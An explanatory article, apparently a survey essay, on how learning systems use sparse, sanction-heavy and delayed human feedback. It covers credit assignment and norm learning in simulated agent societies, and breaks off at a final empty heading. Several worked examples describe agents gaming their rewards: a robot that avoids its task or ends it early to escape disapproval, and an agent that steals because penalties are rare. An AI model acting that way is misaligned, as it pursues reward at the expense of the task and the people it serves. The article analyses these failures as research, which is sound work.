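# Learning from human feedback that is sparse, biased toward sanctions, and given for long action sequences

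## How a system learns from human approval and disapproval

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trying things out and receiving rewards, which are numbers that grade the results. A designer usually writes the rule that produces the rewards before training starts, but for many jobs nobody knows how to write it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a robot that helps around the house and a car in a busy city. One alternative is to have people grade the system as they watch it work.

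A human reward signal is a positive or negative response to a system's behaviour that the system learns from, such as pressing a key for "good", scowling at a robot or clicking a thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. A positive response is praise, and a negative one, from a frown to a penalty, is a sanction. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, list Tetris, a simulated cooking task, a text-based online social world and several robots as cases where people have taught systems this way. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, call such responses evaluative feedback, to distinguish them from corrective feedback, where the teacher also indicates the right action. With evaluative feedback alone, the learner has to work out the right action itself.

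People approve or disapprove of only some of what a system does. They may object more readily than they praise (or the reverse), and they often give one verdict on a long series of actions. A system that doesn't account for these habits can learn something nobody meant to teach it.

### States, actions and rewards

A household robot fetching coffee is at each moment in some state, which includes where it stands and whether the mug in its gripper is full. It then takes an action, such as pouring, turning left or setting the mug down. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Each action leads to a new state and a reward, and the whole sequence of states and actions from the kitchen to the desk is a trajectory. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, presents this standard scheme. One of its examples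 is a robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot's reward is zero most of the time, +1 for each can, and perhaps negative "when somebody yells at it".

What the robot tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with later rewards possibly counted for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the present one. Suppose the coffee robot takes three steps and receives 0, 0 and +1. With γ = 1 the return from the start is 1, and with γ = 0.9 it is 0.81. With γ = 0 it is 0, because the learner counts only the reward that directly follows its action. Researchers call such a learner myopic. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the system's average behavior in that situation. If the robot's usual behavior at the kitchen door leads to an average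 return of 0.5, and turning left there leads to 0.7, turning left has an advantage of 0.2.

It also matters whether the task ends. A single delivery is an episodic task if the robot then goes back to its starting place and no further reward counts, while serving a household all year without such a stop is a continuing task. The designer can often choose how to frame a task. In an example from Sutton and Barto's chapter, a cart must keep a pole upright. The designer can give +1 for every step until the pole falls, or treat the task as continuing and give −1 for each fall, and the best policy in both cases is to keep the pole up.

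Adding the same constant c to every reward can change the best policy in an episodic task, but not in a continuing one. In a continuing task, the expected return from every state rises by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In an episodic task, a longer trajectory collects the constant more times. For example, a robot in a maze that receives −1 for every step does best by reaching the exit quickly. If 2 is added to each reward, the robot receives +1 for every step and does best by never leaving. A trainer who tends to approve, or tends to disapprove, can unintentionally alter a task in much the same way.

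### Three uses of a human response

The simplest way to use a "bad" is to record it as a reward of −1 and have the system maximise its return. The goal is then the sum of people's responses. Knox and Stone warn that the trainer and the program have different objectives. The trainer has a task objective, such as having the coffee arrive, while the program has a learning objective, such as obtaining the largest sum of future human reward. A system can do very well on the learning objective and badly on the task. Sutton and Barto say in their chapter that a reward should express what the designer wants done, not how to do it, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. A person who praises a robot for each sensible-looking step creates the same risk, since the robot may learn to earn praise without completing the task.

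A different approach uses the person's responses as labels to train a model that predicts human reward. The best-known example is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. The learner records each action and the state in which it took it, labels the pair with a number derived from the person's responses, and fits a model that predicts how the person would respond to any action in any state. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), TAMER assumes that the trainer has an internal function that assigns −1, 0 or +1 to every such pair. The system then takes the action with the highest predicted response. Its discount factor is zero, so it does not count predicted responses to later actions.

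TAMER relies on the trainer to consider what an action will lead to before responding to it. Someone who sees the robot carry a full mug towards the desk can approve at once because she knows what will follow. As Kaufmann and colleagues put it, TAMER treats each response as a sample of the return that would follow the action if the system acted optimally afterwards. A later method, COACH, treats the response as an advantage, which depends on the current policy. The same action might therefore earn praise from a trainer while the robot is clumsy and none once it is skilled.

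TAMER fails if the trainer's feedback doesn't account for the future consequences of actions. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) notes that when the feedback consists of ordinary step-by-step rewards, TAMER learns a bad policy because it maximizes only immediate reward. Even when the feedback does account for future consequences, the learned model can contain a policy but not the goal behind it, which Knox and Stone observe forces the trainer to micromanage. If a hallway is blocked, a robot that has learned only which moves please its owner has no basis for finding another route. As a compromise, Knox and Stone's VI-TAMER first learns the predictive model, then uses its predictions as rewards in a planner that looks ahead.

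The response can also serve as evidence about a hidden reward function, one that the person has in mind and has never written down. This is reward inference: working out which reward function would explain what people do or say. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call the literal reading naive, because studies have found that people judge a robot against what they expected of it. They propose to read "good" as a choice of the robot's trajectory over the expected one, and "bad" as the opposite choice. If r is the reward function the person has in mind, then

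P("good") = exp(β·r(actual)) / [exp(β·r(actual)) + exp(β·r(expected))]

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better of the two. An assumption of this sort, about how likely a person is to praise, sanction or stay silent given the behaviour, is a trainer model.

Suppose a robot cuts across a rug when its owner expected it to go round, and she says "bad". The robot starts out thinking it equally likely that she cares about speed or about the rug. If she cares about speed, the short cut is worth 2 and the detour 1. If she cares about the rug, the short cut is worth 0 and the detour 1. With β = 1, the formula gives a 27 per cent chance of "bad" under the speed hypothesis and 73 per cent under the rug hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the robot now puts 73 per cent on the rug hypothesis, and 88 per cent after a second "bad" for the same short cut. It can apply this to rugs in other rooms,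 which it could not do if it only recorded "bad" as −1 for that one trajectory. Jeon and colleagues also get information from the use of an off switch, by comparing what the robot was about to do with stopping at that point and standing still.

The weak point is that the robot never observes the expected trajectory and has to guess it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the person's options can make the inference wrong, and that a robot with a wrong model of the human may infer a worse reward function than a designer could write by hand.

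### Three kinds of unevenness

Sparse feedback covers only a small share of the actions or episodes that a system produces. *Deep TAMER* (2017), a version of TAMER built on neural networks, handles this by storing the responses it receives and learning from them repeatedly. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (2018) treats human responses as neither sparse nor much delayed, and recommends them as a replacement for task rewards that are both. The disagreement depends partly on what human feedback is compared with. A trainer at a keyboard who comments as the robot moves gives frequent feedback compared with a game that gives a reward only on the last move, but we can infer little from that comparison about a user who rates one answer in a great many.

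When feedback is sparse, designers must decide how to treat the steps that nobody commented on. In VI-TAMER, every new step starts with a label of zero, so a step without a response trains the model to predict zero, as if the person had judged it neutral. For their experiments with a simulated car on a hill, Knox and Stone treated silence as missing data and updated the model only when a response had arrived.

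The second kind of unevenness is an imbalance between sanctions and praise. Knox and Stone use the term "reward positivity" for whether a trainer gives more positive responses than negative ones, and by what ratio. The direction of the imbalance varies by setting, so researchers have to establish it case by case. Some researchers argue that people rarely praise others for merely complying with a social norm, but people who trained agents in experiments tended to praise more than they punished.

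How much harm an imbalance between approval and disapproval does depends on the choices already described. Suppose a coffee robot's owner objects to spills and otherwise says nothing. If the robot counts silence as zero and maximises its return, the best it can get is zero, which it can reach by never carrying coffee. If instead sanctions keep arriving as long as a task runs, the robot gains by ending the task early, whether or not it has achieved anything.

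A single score given at the end of a task for the whole trajectory is called an outcome reward. The learner must then work out which earlier actions deserve the reward or penalty, a problem called credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and note that delayed feedback makes it hard to tell whether a result came from luck or good choices. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) uses the usual example of chess, where a win brings +1 after the final move even though earlier moves contributed to it.

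The difficulty of credit assignment is easy to confuse with sparsity. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that sparsity does not measure this difficulty, since one can rewrite a sparse reward function so that every step yields a non-zero number. Adding a constant to every reward would do this without showing which step mattered. Sparse feedback can also be easy to assign, as when an owner comments on one action in fifty but identifies it exactly. If she instead commented on every delivery but never indicated which part she meant, her feedback would be frequent but hard to assign.

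### Ten steps and one "bad"

One morning the coffee robot (1) takes a mug, (2) fills it, (3) adds sugar, (4) stirs, (5) lifts the mug, (6) leaves the kitchen, (7) goes down the hall, (8) enters the study, (9) rolls up to the desk and (10) sets the mug down. Its owner takes a sip and says "bad". She does not take sugar, but the robot has no way of knowing that. It enters the verdict as −1 and has at least these options:

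| Reading | Inferred reward | Lesson for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The last step was bad | 0 for steps 1 to 9, −1 for step 10 | Do not set mugs down on the desk |
| All ten were equally bad | −0.1 for each step | Every part of the job is slightly bad |
| One step was bad, but which one is unknown | −1 for one step, 0 for the other nine; each step is the culprit with probability 0.1 | Find out which |

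Without discounting, each version gives the trajectory a return of −1, so each fits what the owner said, as would any other ten rewards that sum to −1. *SpikeCredit* (2026) makes the general point that many step-by-step explanations are compatible with the same outcome.

A conventional learner records the penalty at step 10, where it arrived, and uses the return to assign blame to earlier steps. With γ = 0.9, the return counted from step 10 is −1, from step 3 about −0.48 and from step 1 about −0.39. The sugar gets less than half as much blame as setting the mug down. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) criticises this approach because it gives every action before the outcome a share of the blame just for coming first, and treats nearness in time as relevance. In a small example from Pignatelli and colleagues, only the first of the agent's several choices affects the outcome.

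When a robot receives a verdict of −1 for ten steps, it can blame all ten equally or suspect one unknown step. The average score per step is −0.1 in both cases, so a learner that stores only averages cannot tell them apart. The two approaches lead to different conclusions the next morning, when the robot pauses instead of adding sugar, repeats the other nine steps and hears "good". If it divides verdicts equally, each step of the second morning gets +0.1, so the nine repeated steps now average zero and adding sugar stays at −0.1. If it is looking for one bad step, it can reason that a bad step among the nine would have drawn another complaint, so it clears all nine and assigns the full −1 to adding sugar.

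The robot can learn this much from two words only if exactly one step was bad and the owner judges consistently. If she had just been in a bad mood on the first morning, the robot would have blamed the sugar without evidence, and with more confidence than the robot that split the blame.

TAMER is close to the single-culprit reading. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the agent is uncertain which time step a signal refers to. Knox and Stone therefore spread each signal over several recent steps, in shares that add up to one and follow an estimate of how long people take to react. This works when the trainer is responding to something she has just seen, as in their grid-world experiments, where a step lasted about 800 milliseconds. It would not trace the disapproval to the sugar, which went into the mug long before anyone tasted the coffee. Asking the person would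 help here. Jeon and colleagues sketch a form of feedback in which a person picks the segment of a trajectory with the highest reward, and a robot that asked for the worst segment instead could learn on the first morning that the sugar was the problem.

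## Learning social norms from disapproval

The coffee robot's owner could at least tell it that the sugar was the problem. A robot that clears tables in a cafeteria works among strangers, who expect it to wait its turn and keep out of their way but have rarely put these expectations into words. It could try to learn them by noticing when people object, but Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) argue in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that it would learn too little from objections alone.

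They define a norm as an instruction to do, or not do, something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Putting milk in coffee is common, but it is only a preference because people don't demand it of each other, whereas standing in line to order the coffee is a norm. Norms that require an action are called prescriptions, and those that forbid one are called prohibitions.

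People rarely praise each other for merely complying with a norm. "Nobody gets praised for standing in line", as Malle and colleagues put it, and approval becomes common only when someone does more than the norm requires. A robot that waits for approval will therefore learn few prescriptions. Disapproval reveals a prohibition only after someone has broken it, and if the robot has to break it first, the people around it suffer the consequences. Disapproval is also rarest where nearly everyone complies, which is the kind of community where a designer would want a robot to learn.

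Suppose that bystanders shout at one litterer in four. In a park where half the visitors litter, a robot watching them sees one sanction for every eight visitors. If only one visitor in a hundred litters, it sees one for every 400. The robot therefore learns the norm against littering more slowly when more people follow it. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) raises the same problem and proposes learning from agents who comply instead of waiting for violations.

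Malle and colleagues support the claim about praise with everyday examples, not counts. The claim also concerns how people treat each other in ordinary life, when nobody has asked them to train anyone.

### Four sources of evidence

On their account, people learn norms from four sources, one of which is disapproval. The most direct is explicit instruction, such as a sign or a spoken rule. Its wording can also convey how strongly a community insists on a norm, since "frowned upon" is weaker than "forbidden". But people seldom state their norms, and when they do, they leave out much of the context. A robot that knows it must be quiet in a library still has to recognise a library, and perhaps also exceptions such as a fire alarm.

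The robot can also watch what other people do. If everyone in the cafeteria carries their own dishes to the counter, it can infer that it should do the same. This method works poorly for prohibitions, because people who obey them usually do nothing an observer could see. It also confuses norms with desires. On a warm day at the beach, many people queue at the ice-cream stand and many people eat ice cream, but only the queueing follows a norm.

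The consequences of a behaviour can help show whether it follows a norm. Everyone in a queue would rather be served at once, so waiting disadvantages them and benefits others, which suggests a norm. To use this evidence, a robot would have to infer what a person wanted and compare what she did with what she gave up. Malle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that no existing algorithm could do this.

The remaining source is approval and disapproval. When someone scolds a queue-jumper, the queue-jumper and the bystanders learn that queue-jumping is prohibited, and the force of the scolding indicates how much people care. Malle and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Brauer and Chaurand, who found that the more deviant people considered a violation, the more likely they were to express disapproval. A robot that counts sanctions will therefore tend to miss milder norms, even if people break them often.

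### Working backwards from a sanction

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) presents a procedure for identifying prohibitions that starts from observed sanctions. The paper tests it on simulated agents in a virtual park. The agents move about, eat and sometimes litter, and a few of them punish littering by yelling or shaking their heads. The procedure assumes that an observer can recognise these reactions as sanctions but has to work out which behaviour they punish.

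The observer keeps a record of recent events. Whenever it sees a sanction, it extracts the last few things that the sanctioned agent did, say the last three, and stores them as an episode. It then counts how many episodes contain each action and discards the actions that fall below a threshold. From the survivors it builds pairs, counts those, discards again, and goes on to longer sequences. It includes repetitions such as littering twice, since a society might tolerate one piece of litter and punish the second. In an example with ten episodes, the counts come out like this:

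| What happened before the sanction | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Eat | 100% |
| Litter | 100% |
| Move | 40% |
| Eat, then litter | 100% |
| Litter, then eat | 50% |
| Eat twice in a row | 10% |
| Litter twice in a row | 0% |

With a threshold of 50 per cent, four candidates remain: eating, littering, eating then littering, and littering then eating. Raising the threshold to 100 per cent removes only the last. Counting cannot rule out eating, because every agent that littered in these episodes had also eaten. This is the credit assignment problem again, and the observer resolves it by asking a nearby agent about each candidate in turn ("Is eating prohibited?") and adopting those that the agent confirms.

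The observer might have worked out on its own that eating was acceptable if it had also looked at agents who ate, used the bin and received no complaint. The procedure uses only episodes that ended in a sanction, so it ignores this evidence.

Asking neighbours makes the procedure fast. Savarimuthu and colleagues simulated 100 agents, four of whom punished littering. In a sample run where only the punishers could confirm a norm, it took 91 rounds for every agent to identify it. When any agent that already held the norm could confirm it, this took seven rounds. A false norm could presumably spread just as quickly if the neighbours were mistaken or lying. Savarimuthu and colleagues acknowledge that agents may lie, and they have agents work out candidate norms before asking partly because a narrow question leaves less room for a misleading answer.

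The procedure can also be used to learn prescriptions, which weakens the claim by Malle and colleagues that sanctions carry no information about them. If a waiter shouts at a diner who leaves no tip, the sanction follows an omission. Savarimuthu and colleagues note that an observer can search for missing events as well as offending ones. That search is harder because the diner also failed to do countless other things. The observer needs to compare him with diners the waiter did not shout at, and notice that they tipped.

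The more serious difficulty arises when sanctions stop, because the agents periodically re-examine their norms and delete any for which they no longer find evidence. In one simulation the punishers had all left one part of the park by about round 463, and by round 560 the norms against littering and eating had both disappeared there, partly because agents who knew the norms had moved away and newcomers arrived knowing none. Deleting a norm makes sense if nobody enforces it any more, but, as Savarimuthu and colleagues point out, sanctions also stop when everybody has accepted the norm and follows it. An agent that deletes the norm in that case will discover its mistake when it is sanctioned for breaking it.

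The two groups disagree about what a norm is. Savarimuthu and colleagues hold that sanctions distinguish a norm from a convention, while Malle and colleagues hold that a community could have a norm it never needed to enforce. If Malle and colleagues are right, the deletion rule fails in the communities where norms work best, because people there rarely need to enforce them. A robot could reduce this risk by requiring more evidence to delete a norm than to adopt one. It could also draw on sanctions that other agents have seen, as the simulated agents can in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021).

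The method does not work when sanctions are delayed. A driver who gets a ticket two days after speeding has done thousands of things in between, and the offence is no longer in the observer's record. Savarimuthu and colleagues expect most social norms to come with immediate sanctions. That is plausible when people shout at litterers, but less so when a neighbour quietly stops inviting someone round.

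### When a penalty becomes a price

An agent can know that a norm exists without having a reason to follow it. In another simulation by Savarimuthu and colleagues, sanctions changed where agents littered but did not stop them from littering. These agents had no way to identify norms and pursued only their own satisfaction. A litterer gained one point for littering and lost one point when punished. The litterers moved to the society that had no punishers, and when the punishers later moved there, the litterers returned to the society they had left.

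Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe the same problem with a shop. An agent has 50 dollars and sees a trinket that is worth 60 to it and costs 30. It can buy the trinket, leave without it, or walk out with it unpaid. If the shop catches it stealing, it receives a penalty of 100. Each moment in the shop also costs 0.1, which is too small to matter here. Let p be the chance of being caught. The expected returns are:

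Buying: 60 − 30 = 30

Stealing: 60 − 100p

Stealing has the higher return whenever 100p is less than 30, which means p is under 0.3. At p = 0.1, stealing returns 50 on average. The expected penalty is then 10, while buying the trinket costs 30, so a system that maximises its return will weigh one against the other and steal. A harsher penalty helps only if it is large enough to make up for how seldom the shop applies it. If the shop catches one thief in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 3,000 before buying has the higher return.

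Those are averages, and an individual learner may have worse information. If p is 0.1 and the agent steals ten times, it has a 35 per cent chance of never receiving the penalty. It would then have no evidence from its own experience that anyone objects to theft.

The learner goes wrong because it uses the sanction only as a negative reward. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), in which simulated agents learn norms without any sanctions, distinguishes between a sanction as evidence that a norm exists and as a motive to comply. A penalty of 100 that arrives one time in ten is a weak motive, since it lowers the expected value of stealing by only 10. But a single penalty may be enough evidence of the norm. If the agent concludes that the shopkeeper objects to every theft and merely fails to notice most of them, it should subtract 100 for each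 theft, whether or not it is punished. Stealing is then worth −40, and buying is clearly better.

The agent cannot reach this conclusion from the frequency of penalties alone. If a shopkeeper penalizes one theft in ten, he may object to every theft but notice only a tenth of them, or he may notice them all and object to only that many. To distinguish these cases, the agent needs a model of the trainer that separates noticing from objecting, and independent evidence such as whether the shopkeeper was looking. People already understand this distinction when they enter a shop, but a standard reinforcement learner has only the rewards.

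Arnold and colleagues add that the same problem can affect agents that only observe others. A system that used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour, would learn to shoplift from watching successful shoplifters. They give this as an illustration and report no training run, but the arithmetic holds for any learner that weights a penalty by how often it occurs.

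### Starting with some norms built in

If the penalty is a poor way to convey "do not steal", a designer can state the rule directly. Arnold and colleagues propose writing norms in a formal language and using them as constraints. The agent first narrows its choices to those that satisfy the norms as far as possible, and only then maximises its reward. In the shop, this rules out leaving with an unpaid trinket, so buying is the best remaining option whatever the value of p. They give a similar example on a three-by-three grid, where an agent can finish in either of two corners. One corner is easier to reach and may carry the higher reward, but a norm forbids it, so the agent learns to go to the other.

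An explicit norm can also refer to the past. For example, whether a caregiving robot may lift a patient depends on whether she agreed beforehand. A reward based only on the present situation and action cannot express this norm unless the description of the situation includes her agreement. Arnold and colleagues give a small case where the right action in one state alternates depending on what happened just before. Any fixed policy based only on the present state is wrong half the time, and no reward function over those states can capture the correct behaviour.

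Designers can't write down every norm in advance, and neither group suggests they should. Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid in which the robot starts with legal, moral and social norms suited to its role, then revises them by watching people, taking instruction, noticing approval and disapproval, and asking for advice. A robot that starts with norms against theft and littering doesn't have to steal or face constant disapproval to learn them.

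Someone has to choose the starting norms. Malle and colleagues propose using scientific research to identify the norms that hold for a robot "in a particular role in a particular community". Their preliminary research suggests that this would still require much judgement. They asked people to state the norms for everyday scenes and ranked the eight leading answers. Prevalence ranged from 94 per cent for the first norm to 21 per cent for the eighth. Someone would still have to decide whether a norm at 21 per cent belongs in the robot, and whose answers count when a community is divided.

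Arnold and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that reinforcement learning also depends on a reward function that somebody supplied. In their shop example, a designer chose the penalty of 100, which determines the odds at which theft becomes worthwhile. With the hybrid, people can at least read and dispute that choice. I think that is a real advantage, though it doesn't settle who gets to choose.

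The updating half of the hybrid receives the same uneven feedback. If the robot may delete built-in norms that nobody enforces, it will slowly lose them in a well-behaved community, but forbidding deletion would leave the designer's mistakes in place. Some teachers will also mislead the robot on purpose, as Twitter users did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which soon sounded like a Nazi supporter. Malle and colleagues answer that children face bad teachers too, and that communities must make up for the failings of some members, but this is a lot to expect of a community that seldom comments on compliance.

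### Learning obligations by watching shoppers

A robot could also get its starting norms from people or programs that already behave well. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) tests this in a simulated supermarket, where shoppers fetch a basket, collect food, pay and leave. The learner watches demonstrations. If it has seen only one action in a given state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats any action it has not seen as forbidden until it learns otherwise.

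Scheutz and Little gave the learner 1,000 demonstrations for the task of walking to the baskets. It found an obligatory action for 278 (80 per cent) of the 349 positions where it had to decide what to do, which left little to learn by trial and error. It completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed around 1,500 attempts to do well. They also report that their learner committed no violations. An ordinary learner practising a full shopping trip could commit more than 50 in a single early attempt.

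These results don't show that a system can learn norms without sanctions. The demonstrators for the basket task were also reinforcement learners, and automatic monitors had penalised them by 50 points for each violation, such as bumping into a shelf or another shopper. Unlike the shopkeeper in the earlier example, the monitors caught every violation. The new learner avoided the violations because it learned from programs that had already committed them and been penalised.

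The learner also cannot tell a norm from a habit. Most of its 278 "obligations" are directions to walk in, such as north at a particular tile, which no supermarket requires. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action the learner takes to be obligatory may just be the best one available, which is another form of the ice-cream problem. They get closer to recognisable norms with a second procedure, which compares two complete shopping trips, finds the places that both shoppers visited and checks what changed between them. From this the learner infers that a shopper must get a basket, pick up items, pay for them and leave, although getting a basket, unlike paying, may be only a convenience.

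Compliance with prohibitions is invisible, so the learner treats every unseen action as forbidden. This rule assumes that demonstrators never break the norms. If one of them walked out without paying from a spot where the others had turned towards the till, the learner would list both actions as permitted. The rule also assumes that every action has its intended effect. That is true in the simulation, but a real robot that somebody nudges off course may enter a state that no demonstrator entered, where it has no permitted action.

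## Public sanctions in simulated societies

In a well-behaved park, a robot that learns from people shouting at litterers sees one sanction for every 400 visitors. If a hundred such robots, each in its own park, shared a log, it would gain one sanction for every four visitors that each robot watched. Vinitsky and colleagues tried this kind of pooling in simulated societies where every agent receives a record of all sanctions, whoever gave them. They compare the record to gossip, and to a database in which self-driving cars could store every honk. The agents don't share their rewards or policies, so people could contribute to the record too, for example by honking, without having to report their rewards from moment to moment, which they can't do.

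A sanction in these societies is a zap from a short-range beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap within 50 steps costs the target 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. The agents also zap each other for selfish reasons, such as getting to a berry first, and the record lists those zaps as disapproval too.

### A classifier and a motive

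The agents are ordinary reinforcement learners with two additions. Vinitsky and colleagues call this design the classifier norm model. One addition is a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish what an agent sees. It learns from a record of every moment when an agent had another in range and its punishment beam was ready. Each entry contains the image the agent saw and whether it fired.

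The other addition is an incentive to punish in line with the group. An agent gets a small extra reward for zapping when its classifier estimates the probability of a sanction at 50 per cent or more, and a penalty for zapping when the probability is lower. In one of the two games, the reward is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.4. An agent that doesn't zap gets neither.

An agent still learns to follow the norm by losing reward when others zap it, and neither addition rewards it for complying. Pooling makes the punishers more consistent, which gives each agent a clearer signal about its own conduct.

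The record labels every unused opportunity to zap as approval. On a motorway, this would mean counting every time a driver could have honked at another car but didn't as approval, even though she may not have been looking or may have thought the offence too small. Vinitsky and colleagues note that one could instead count every failure to reward someone as disapproval. They chose their version because research on norms is mostly about negative sanctions.

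The training procedure moderates the label's effect by giving equal total weight to the 32 zaps and the 1,024 opportunities without a zap in each batch. Suppose agents zapped grey agents in 60 of 2,000 opportunities and red agents in 40 of 7,800. The raw rates are 3 per cent and about 0.5 per cent, so a classifier trained on raw counts would never predict a zap. But grey agents account for 60 per cent of the zaps and only 20 per cent of the opportunities without one. With equal weights, the classifier's output for grey is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent, and for red it is 33 per cent.

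The classifier thus picks out behaviour that draws sanctions more often than average, even if most instances go unpunished. This makes it suitable for communities that rarely sanction anyone. However, it will also tend to label some behaviour as disapproved in any community, including one whose members zap each other more or less at random.

### Better aim, not more zaps

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games. In the first, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of each colour grow faster the more of that colour there are, so the group does best by planting a single colour, but half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the second game, apples grow well only if the agents focus on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution, and each agent again gets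 more reward by eating while others clean.

In both games, an agent's colour shows its past behaviour. The agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and turns grey if it eats without working. The classifier needs these colours because its input is a single image with no history.

The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm (A3C) without the classifier or the motive. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the most common colour made up more than half of all berries on average in groups with the classifier norm model, whereas an even mix would give each colour a third. These groups also collected more reward than the comparison groups, even after subtracting the harm from zaps. The results followed the same pattern in 10 runs of the cleaning game.

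The total number of zaps barely differed in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game. So in the berry game, the benefit came from whom the agents zapped. Agents that planted the leading colour became less likely to be zapped relative to those that planted another colour or only ate.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the effect of pooling by running the cleaning game with classifiers that each learned only from sanctions their own agent had observed. Groups of these agents did better than the comparison agents but worse than groups with the full record, probably because each classifier had far fewer examples. The results are averages over ten runs, and the plot omits the spread between runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

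Pooling adds examples but does not make each one more informative. If bystanders let three in four litterers go unpunished, the common log will show the same proportion, however long it gets. Pooling also assumes that contributors enforce the same norms. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that cars could use a database of honks to adapt to driving customs in different cities, but this would work only if the database recorded where each honk took place.

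Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier partway through, after 50 million steps in the cleaning game. When its training continued, the group's reward rose sharply early on and then fell. They are not certain why. Agents may have kept zapping cooperative agents by accident, which the classifier then learned to recommend. Or, once nobody misbehaves, the classifier might forget how to recognise misbehaviour because it no longer sees examples of it being punished. The rule that deletes a norm when sanctions for breaking it stop has the same problem. Freezing the classifier avoids this, but the agent then cannot detect when a community's norms have changed.

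### How a group settles on blue

No agent in the berry game prefers blue berries, yet some groups ended up growing mostly blue. If agents happen to plant a little more blue early on and zap those who don't, the classifiers learn this pattern. The motive then rewards more zaps of the same kind, so even agents that would rather eat red or green risk being zapped for planting them.

A norm like this can form when a group has several stable ways to cooperate and no agent checks which one is best. The classifier learns what the group punishes, regardless of whether the punishment does any good. These groups still gained something, because a blue field grows faster than a mixed one. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in other games the method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

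A classifier that relies on appearance is also dangerous. In the games, an agent's colour reliably shows what it has been doing, but among people, a visible feature such as clothing or skin colour may correlate with sanctions because the people who sanction are prejudiced. A classifier trained on their sanctions would learn to predict these prejudiced sanctions, and the added motive would reward a robot for acting on the same prejudice.

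### A taboo on a harmless berry

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) made sanctions more frequent by giving simulated agents a pointless extra rule. The agents forage for berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous, and a hundred steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries and has no good way to tell which one was responsible.

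The experiment has three conditions. In the first there are no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry is taboo, and an agent that eats one immediately changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it cannot see its own mark. The third condition keeps this taboo and adds an identical one for a harmless berry, which Köster and colleagues call a silly rule. The agents can punish each other with a beam, with these effects in points:

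| Target of the beam | Effect on the punisher | Effect on the target | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Firing without regard to marks is profitable only if more than four in seven targets (57 per cent) are marked. Few agents reach this rate at first, and they begin by learning to stop punishing unmarked agents. They then get better at chasing and hitting marked ones, and punishments rise. They start to avoid the taboo berries only after this, and punishments fall because there is less to punish.

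Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations under each of the two conditions with taboos. Each population had twelve agents, eight of which played in any one episode of 1,000 steps. Without rules, agents never learned to spend less time poisoned. With the taboo on the poisonous berry, they learned to do so quickly, because a penalty came soon after they ate the berry. The group's total reward was also higher than without rules, even though every punishment takes at least 20 points from the group.

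Adding the silly rule also raised group reward in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, and the increase was significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022). The first two differences remain significant after correction for the ten comparisons. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, although there were twice as many to avoid.

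Their explanation is that agents can apply what they learn about enforcing one rule to another, but have to learn to comply with each rule separately. Chasing a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it ate, so violations of the silly rule give punishers extra practice. To comply, an agent has to learn about each berry individually, which it can do faster once punishment is swift and reliable.

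The evidence for this sequence is good but uneven. Among populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). In populations with the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance in 15 populations. Köster and colleagues also tested agents individually in a room containing only one berry or one marked agent. Agents trained with the silly rule punished faster and were more inclined to leave the poisonous berry alone, even with nobody else in the room to influence them.

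The extra rule also has drawbacks. A 2021 manuscript version, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, notes that agents with the silly rule were consistently better at avoiding poison, but the group earned more reward only in the middle of training. Enforcing a useless rule uses up reward, and avoiding berries may make agents slower in general.

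### Which kind of sparsity the silly rule relieves

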